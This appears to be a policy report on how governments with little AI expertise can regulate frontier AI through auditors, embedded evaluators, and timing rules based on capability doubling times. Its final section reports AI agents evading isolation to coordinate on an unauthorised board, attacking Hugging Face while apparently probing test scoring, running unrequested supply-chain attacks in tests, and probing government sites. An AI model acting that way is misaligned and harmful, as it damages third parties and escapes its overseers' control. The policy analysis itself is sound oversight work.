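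The fourth assumption is a problem for the plan. If Amodei's forecast of serious harm within 6 to 12 months is right, slow preparation will come too late, just as a slow law would. Winter and Bullock's own argument that preparation is slow, if correct, makes their proposal less useful to anyone who expects trouble soon.

They answer that this is a reason to start immediately and spend heavily. That is a fair but partial answer, since a licensing agency would need the same experts and take at least as long to set up. They also accept that preparation may stop being enough, writing that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and grave risks are appearing. They do not explain what a half-prepared government should do at that point.

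A government can avoid part of the difficulty by doing the quick things first. Congress could put a reporting duty in the same bill as a conditional rule based on a test that UK AISI already runs. A secure laboratory and a large team of experts would take longer. If a government started with the laboratory and delayed the reporting rule until it had the staff to read every report properly, it could easily have neither when it needed them.

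## The case for relying on outside evaluators and auditors

A government short of experts can also decide what AI developers have to achieve and have private organisations with the right expertise test whether they have achieved it. Listed companies already have to hire outside accountants to audit their books, and many countries let private classification societies inspect ships on their behalf.

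The main attraction of outside evaluators is speed. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already employ people who can test frontier models, and they don't have to follow civil service pay scales. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated and published their findings by the end of August (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

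### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, later of Anthropic, worked out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Suppose a government wants to stop chatbots from helping novices build biological weapons. It sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which testers posing as novices get past a model's safeguards, and leaves the method open. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. One might specialise in monitoring hardware and another in risk assessment tools. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator, which regulates it directly. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome, and can withdraw the licence of one that isn't.

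Competition among private regulators should make regulation cheaper and more inventive, because a regulator that finds an easier way to meet the government's target will win customers. But the easiest way for a regulator to lower its price is to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government fixes how well regulators must achieve the public goal, so they should not compete on that. Their scheme therefore depends on the government's ability to measure the outcome.

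The government could judge a regulator's work on common harms, such as fraud, by counting cases, but catastrophes are too rare for that. If a lax regulator raised the chance of a disaster to 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without one, and the government would see a perfect record. It would have to use another measure, such as how often testers get past the safeguards, and somebody in government would have to know whether those tests were any good.

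Auditors would also have only a handful of frontier developers to sell to, so an auditor that annoys one of them could lose a large part of its business. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

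*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a fuller version of the proposal, concedes that the model will not work in all circumstances but urges governments to make room for it quickly. The updated text cites support from Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry.

### What California enacted

An early version of California's SB 813 came close to creating a regulatory market. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This presumption, which the legislature later dropped, would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also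 to look for whichever body gave it most easily.

The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. Those that do can choose their auditor and pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives auditors no right to see what a developer wants to withhold and does not require the developer to fix the problems they find.

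The remaining incentive to get an audit is a provision about lawsuits. If a developer's model causes harm, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Oddly, the provision covers any audit, whatever the result, though a plaintiff's lawyer would presumably bring up a bad one.

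A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter with auditors than SB 813 is with developers. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California law on AI must first join a state register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. They must include in their reports remedies for the deficiencies they find. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Newsom has since ordered the agency to move faster, and the criteria for verification organisations are now due by May 2027.

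California has regulated AI auditors before requiring anybody to use them. This order makes sense because compulsory audits without competent auditors would mostly produce paperwork. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). To limit this problem, the law requires the agency to follow existing auditing standards where practicable. OpenAI supported both bills. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028.

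In November, a panel of four experts that included Hadfield recommended that California require audits and license the auditors. The auditors would turn state standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In an emergency, state officials could order a developer to shut down a model. All of this would need new legislation.

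The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. That would relieve the pressure Saurous described, since auditors would no longer depend on developers to rehire them. It would also remove much of the competition that regulatory markets rely on. For rare catastrophes this is probably an improvement, because a government that cannot easily spot a lenient auditor should not let developers choose their own.

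### Federal promises and a draft law

The AI companies that signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This is a narrow standard, because a model that is very good at hacking may be working as intended. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

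The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations, Transformer reports. CAISI would license and oversee these verification organisations, and would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. The two representatives have not introduced the bill, and a clause overriding state laws has left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. If it did pass, CAISI's officials, who now report informally to the White House, would decide who may audit OpenAI or Anthropic.

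### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. OpenAI says the scheme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, so it evidently thinks a company can meet those commitments with assessors it chose itself.

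The assessors can see much that outsiders normally cannot. Depending on the assessment, their access can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

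But OpenAI decides much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which staff they may interview, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

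Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme despite these limits because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily. The main sanction for bad findings is embarrassment. One of the scheme's better features, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least discount its conclusions accordingly.

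Funding is another difficulty. The summer investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At that price, 25 investigations would use up CAISI's annual appropriation. The investigators had six days on site and so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them, so that they needn't depend on the companies they examine.

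| Scheme | Must developers have an auditor? | Who picks the auditor? | Must developers act on a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | Yes, under the private regulator's rules |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | No |
| White House Accord | Only as a promise | The company, in OpenAI's case | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No, OpenAI volunteered | OpenAI | No |
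| Draft Great American AI Act | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | No |
| California panel's proposals | Yes | Possibly the state | Yes, if the state orders a shutdown |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how delegation can go wrong even when the regulator has plenty of experts. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work, and flying became much safer over that time. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own.

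When the FAA began certifying the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing ended up assessing MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, letting it move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but some of its key certification engineers did not. Also in 2016, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

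An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had a little over 40 people to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the respondents who did this work had perceived undue pressure.

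Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the agency itself estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

METR and Apollo are more independent of OpenAI than Boeing's employees were of Boeing, so the comparison is harsh, but some of the weaknesses are similar. OpenAI has a say in who examines it, and a developer can keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after assessing the weaker version. An audit is of little use unless it specifies which version of a model it covers. Congress responded to the crashes with a law that gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who do delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.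 A law on AI auditors could copy both provisions.

### Supervising the checkers

A government that relies on outside auditors needs fewer experts than one that tests every model itself, but it needs some who are good enough to catch a bad auditor. It could test auditors cheaply by adapting a method used in medicine. American medical laboratories must regularly analyse samples from outside programmes, which check their results. A government could similarly plant flaws in an openly available model, without any developer's permission, and see whether auditors find them.

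A government could test auditors by planting ten flaws and passing those who find at least eight. If a competent auditor finds each flaw 90 per cent of the time and a careless one finds it half the time, about 93 per cent of competent auditors would pass, but only about 5 per cent of careless ones would. A small team could run such a test, though it would need people who knew which flaws were realistic.

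The test would reveal incompetence, but it wouldn't reveal whether an auditor who found a serious problem in a real model would understate it to keep a customer. To catch that, officials would need the unredacted findings and the power to repeat a sample of the work.

Officials can also check an auditor's reasoning without being able to redo the analysis. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), which is mainly about handing decisions to AI systems, describes how American courts do this with expert agencies. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical conclusion is right, but they can require it to give its real reasons and show that it considered all the evidence. An official with modest technical knowledge could notice that an auditor had tested only the model's weakest version, or had accepted a developer's refusal without explanation. Such checks would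 have helped less with MCAS, where the evidence that mattered never reached the right engineers.

Financial auditing suggests that supervising auditors properly is expensive. After Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. Its 2024 budget was nearly $400 million, almost 40 times CAISI's appropriation, and most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies. The board oversees the auditors of thousands of companies, so supervising the auditors of a few AI developers should cost far less. A few dozen specialists might be enough, although nobody has tried this.

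California's SB 813 appropriates no money, and the working groups that help write its criteria must include engineers from AI companies. The state will therefore learn what makes a good audit partly from the companies being audited. It could balance their advice by hiring a few former evaluators, and it will need them when two designated auditors disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

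## What delay costs when capabilities grow fast

When Governor Newsom brought forward California's criteria for AI auditors, he cut the wait from about 16 months to 8. How much that matters depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime.

The most widely used measure of that speed is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours, it should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The doubling time is the time in which the horizon doubles. A policy lag is the time between recognising a problem and having a measure that works in practice. The growth that happens during it is:

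growth = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If models' time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold over California's original wait and fourfold over the shorter one. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow about fivefold over the original wait and a little more than twofold over the shorter one.

### How long governments take

With a doubling time of four months, a 12-month lag allows eightfold growth and a 24-month lag allows 64-fold growth. With a doubling time of seven months, the same lags allow about 3.3-fold and 11-fold growth. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and by a factor of six after two, so the longer a legislature takes, the harder it is to predict what it will be regulating.

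| Measure | Lag | Growth, four-month doubling | Growth, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US federal hire | About 100 days | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules, from draft to legal effect | 4 months | 2x | 1.5x |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, from first bill to duties on platforms | 23 months | 54x | 10x |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | About 55,000x | About 500x |

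China's regulators moved quickly because they could issue the rules themselves, without a vote in the legislature. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, was quick by congressional standards. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and almost nobody voted against it, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. These figures probably understate the lag, because a law can be in force for some time before it works.

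The 55,000-fold figure is unreliable because nobody measured a four-month doubling time over the full 63 months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is still a 180-fold increase in under three years, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act against either model.

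### How reliable the doubling times are

METR, which introduced the measure, pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the measure had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the measure would grow by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17 during a 12-month lag.

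Simply using the latest and fastest figure would be a mistake, because it rests on the fewest models, and those models were close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

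The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the estimate is. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Calculations of growth over a policy lag use only the doubling time, so uncertainty about the horizons does not affect them. However,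 the doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, which reached 40 minutes in December 2024. If the noisy estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is roughly right, the horizon grew about 18-fold in the next 14 months, even though further gains should have been harder.

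On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title fairly describes the problem. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But progress was still exponential on some tasks that a computer can mark.

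### What happens on real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear right answer, unlike the work in most jobs. AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

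By October, OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in those seven months, which is consistent with a doubling time of seven months or less. However, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

Agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmark projections suggest, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas the projections gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. The gap is widening, he finds, because OpenAI's task length at that success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

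If real work trailed the benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, governments would have about five doublings of extra time, which is 20 months at a four-month doubling time and nearly three years at a seven-month one. That is long enough to pass a law, and they would have longer if Naam is right that the gap is widening. But an attacker can often try again after a failure, so an agent that fails half the time may be good enough to break into networks even if it is useless for accounting.

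### A straight line and a curve

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A reader might conclude from Epoch's roughly straight line that AI is improving steadily, but from METR's chart that it is accelerating sharply.

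The two charts are largely consistent. Naam notes that about five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Neither scale is a natural measure of danger, so plotting progress in hours is no reason for a politician to find AI more alarming.

Progress may also be speeding up. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the whole frontier sped up that much, a four-month doubling time would fall to just over two months, and a 12-month lag would allow 52-fold growth instead of eightfold.

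Planners have good reasons not to rely on that figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

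### Longer tasks and greater danger

Danger does not grow in proportion to a model's time horizon, because it often depends on whether the model can finish a particular job. A model that completes 31 steps of UK AISI's 32-step network attack has not taken over the network, so the last step matters far more than the first 20. The time horizon may therefore double several times without changing the danger, and the next doubling may increase it a great deal.

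Harm also depends on who has the model and what defenders are doing. If a developer gives hospitals a new bug-finding model three months before everyone else, the risk to hospitals could fall even while the time horizon doubles. Some dangerous projects also differ greatly from METR's tests. METR (2026) points out that most projects that take people months require collaboration, while all the tasks in its suite are self-contained.

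A government can use the growth in AI capabilities over a policy lag to estimate how out of date its knowledge will be, but not how much harm to expect. If a rule takes two years, the government should avoid including anything that depends on what models can do today.

### Legal thresholds that age

Many AI laws depend on fixed numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26. Legislators like such thresholds because developers can work out before training whether the law will apply, and officials can check without a laboratory.

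One problem is that developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that just reaches California's threshold today would have an equally capable successor at one-eighth of the threshold in two years. After about 27 months, such a successor would also fall below the EU's lower threshold. Both laws would then still apply to the old model but not to a new one that was just as dangerous.

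The threshold can also end up covering too many companies. If a typical developer uses four times as much computing power each year, one that trains at a sixteenth of the threshold today will reach it in two years. Legislators who meant to regulate three or four large companies could also be regulating a start-up whose model is far behind the frontier.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to work out an answer. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards its total, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions, so some of this progress does not raise the total. Rules tied only to the scale of training are therefore likely to be incomplete, as Xavier concludes.

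Updating the threshold often limits the damage. If the eight-month assumption is right, a threshold that legislators update every year drifts by a factor of about 2.8 between updates, compared with 23 for one they update every three years. A law could also use computing power to decide which models to test, and base any restriction on the results. Errors would then do less harm, because the developer of a harmless model would face only a test.

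### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting also has benefits, because a government may learn something that changes its decision. In a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to measure this benefit. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, comparing expected costs and benefits today makes the irreversible choice look better than it is. Economists call the correction quasi-option value.

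Suppose a dam would be worth 60 to a region. The valley it would flood has an even chance of containing a plant with medical uses, and is worth 100 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The valley is therefore worth 50 on average, so if the government had to decide now, it should build the dam. But suppose it can spend a year surveying the valley first, at a cost of 5, then keep the valley if it finds the plant and build the dam if it doesn't. The average result is worth 80, or 75 after subtracting the cost of waiting, which is more than the 60 from building now.

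A government that waited but ignored the survey would build the dam a year late and get 55. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value. It exists only if somebody does the survey and the government acts on the result.

Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever policy preserves more good choices for later. People often use it against early regulation, since a law is hard to repeal, but it applies just as well to letting a company release model weights that nobody can recall. A government can find out which policy preserves more good choices only by looking at the details. Winter and Bullock accept that both dangers are real, which is why they want to spend so much on government technical capacity in the meantime.

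### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is the best-known attempt to apply such reasoning to AI. It models an economy with many sectors, such as schools, banks and power companies. Each can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it is harmful, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

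In a simplified form, it is worth switching a sector when:

N − O > p × r × s × [O / (d − g) + (D − 1) × N / (d − G)]

N and O are the output from the new and old technologies, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, p is the probability that the technology is harmful, r is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and s is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss, which is the old output it can no longer go back to plus any damage beyond the value of what it produces. D is the damage as a multiple of output, d is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

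In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it would cause a disaster after 20 years on average, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Even in the least vulnerable sector, where damage just equals output, the new technology must be 25 per cent better than the old one to be worth adopting at the initial level of risk.

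If damages are large, faster improvement in the new technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a better technology also does more damage. In the most vulnerable sector, where the damage is five times output, no improvement is enough to justify adoption until p falls below a certain level. That level is about 14 per cent if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, but only 2 per cent if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Full adoption takes around 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one.

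The prospect of lasting growth is a second reason for patience. If the new technology keeps growing quickly forever, starting a few years late loses only a small share of its benefits, because nearly all of them lie in the future. A disaster that traps the economy could destroy far more.

In this model, society learns slowly, by watching nothing go wrong. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, one year without incident lowers p from 20 per cent to about 19, and 20 such years lower it to about 8. A testing agency that could learn faster would be very valuable, because society could have the technology's benefits sooner.

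### What the model leaves out

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the numbers are hugely uncertain and that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so the 60 years shouldn't be taken literally. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the value of its output, the main result reverses, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. Faster adoption can also be right if good rules prevent misuse. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance of large damage justifies a longer delay.

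The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. In practice, schools that try a chatbot learn things that no laboratory would. A complete ban would cut off this information, so there is a case for letting a few sectors experiment. The model's growth rates describe economic output, so METR's doubling time cannot simply be inserted into the formula.

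Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out policy lag, its most important omission for a government short of experts. The planner in the model can stop a sector from adopting a technology on the first day, but a real government that decides on a restriction today may not have it in force for two years. In the meantime, companies decide whether to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt too early when other people bear part of the damage, and that they may start in the wrong sectors. For instance, AI-written disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy.

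The ideal remedy is a tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that companies there would ignore, but governments lack the detailed information this would require. A cruder alternative is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until it has a better record. This still requires some knowledge of where the dangers are, but a government with modest technical capacity is more likely to manage a short list of dangerous uses than hundreds of tax rates.

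The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This is a serious argument for relying on liability when a company can pay for the harm it causes. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, because the company may go bankrupt before compensating its victims, and those who died cannot be compensated.

### A worked decision

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is, it will cause a loss of 100 unless the government does something. Let h be the share of that loss that would fall before the government has the capacity to write a good rule. The government has three options:

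- **A strict rule now.** It costs 10 whether or not the AI is dangerous, prevents 40 per cent of the loss, and nobody can change it later.
- **Waiting while building capacity.** The capacity costs 1. If the AI proves dangerous, the government then adopts a better rule, which costs 5 and prevents 80 per cent of the remaining loss.
- **Waiting with a light rule.** The government does the same but adds a light rule now, such as incident reporting. This costs 2 more and prevents 20 per cent of the early loss.

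The strict rule has an expected total loss of 40, made up of 10 for the rule itself and a 50 per cent chance of losing 60. Waiting has an expected total loss of 13.5 + 40h, made up of 1 for capacity, 2.5 on average for the later rule, 50h for the early harm and 10 × (1 − h) for the late harm that gets through. Adding the light rule to waiting adds 2 and saves 10h, for a total of 15.5 + 30h.

| Share of the loss that comes early (h) | Strict rule now | Waiting | Waiting with a light rule |
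|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | **17.5** | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 33.5 | **30.5** |
| 0.9 | **40** | 49.5 | 42.5 |

Waiting is best if h is below 0.2. The light rule is best from there up to about 0.82, and the strict rule is best above that. The light rule is best over such a wide range because it is cheap and leaves the government free to do something better later. This depends on the numbers. If the light rule prevented only 5 per cent of the early loss, it would never be the best option.

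### From doubling times to h

Fast growth makes h larger because the danger would arrive sooner. Suppose that, if this kind of AI is dangerous at all, the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten doublings of the time horizon, and that the whole loss occurs when it does. Then h is the number of doublings before the government is ready, divided by ten.

| Time needed to build capacity | h with four-month doubling | Best option | h with seven-month doubling | Best option |
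|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.15 | Waiting | 0.09 | Waiting |
| 18 months | 0.45 | Light rule | 0.26 | Light rule |
| 36 months | 0.90 | Strict rule | 0.51 | Light rule |

Whether AI capabilities double every four months or every seven therefore often doesn't change the decision, and how long the government takes to get ready matters more. In this example, the doubling time changes the best option only if the government needs between about 8 and 14 months, or between about 33 and 57 months, to get ready.

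A more important assumption is that waiting leads to a better rule. Suppose the later rule prevents only 40 per cent of the remaining loss, no more than today's strict rule does. Waiting then costs 33.5 + 20h and the light rule costs 35.5 + 10h, so the strict rule is the best choice when h exceeds 0.45. If the government builds the capacity but never passes a later rule, waiting costs 51 and the strict rule is best for any value of h.

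But the example also understates the loss under the strict rule, because it assumes that the rule works immediately. If the rule took as long to come into force as the capacity takes to build, it would prevent none of the early loss, and the total loss would rise to 40 + 20h. Waiting would then lead to a smaller loss at every value of h. So anyone who expects a disaster within a year should prefer a rule that works quickly over a licensing law.

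### Evidence about h

Much of the disagreement described in earlier sections is about h. If the government needs two years to build capacity, Amodei's warning of serious harm within 6 to 12 months implies that h could be close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, which implies that most of the harm would come later. This is an empirical question that some evidence could settle.

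The most useful data for officials would be the dates when a model first completes a dangerous task in a test, when somebody first uses a model to do the same thing in the real world, and when openly available models catch up. A long gap between the test and the real event would mean a smaller h. UK AISI can supply the test dates, and compulsory incident reports would supply the others. Success rates on real work, like those OpenAI publishes, would help too, especially if companies reported them for tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

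The value of h also depends on how the harm is spread over time. If most of it would come from one early catastrophe, h depends almost entirely on when that happens. But if fraud and cyberattacks grow steadily as more criminals use AI, much of the loss will come late even if the first cases appear tomorrow. A government that sees early harm should therefore not assume that h is high.

The government can lower h by paying to be ready sooner. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the time needed to build capacity from 18 months to 6 lowers h from 0.45 to 0.15, and the expected cost of the best option falls from 29 to 19.5. The capacity originally cost 1, so the government could spend up to ten times as much to get it a year earlier and still reduce the total expected cost.

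## Whether national security stakes call for speed

The best evidence that serious harm could come before governments are ready concerns cyberattacks. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated a new model as "High" in cyber risk for the first time. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the top level. The 2025 version of its framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

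OpenAI evaluated its own model, Astra, but the rating had a downside for the company, which limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

UK AISI's tests are more independent. Its 32-step simulated network attack measures what a model can do when told to attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

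In September the institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) against targets outside its task. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Customers get a version with the safeguards on, but the Hugging Face attack began inside a developer's own test.

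### How late governments heard

In that test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, so a serious attack can start without an enemy behind it.

The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Even if a law had required developers to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them, officials would still have waited a week to learn who was responsible. Reporting deadlines help only if developers monitor their own systems well enough to notice incidents.

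Other incidents took longer to become public.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents accessed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme | June | Late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July |
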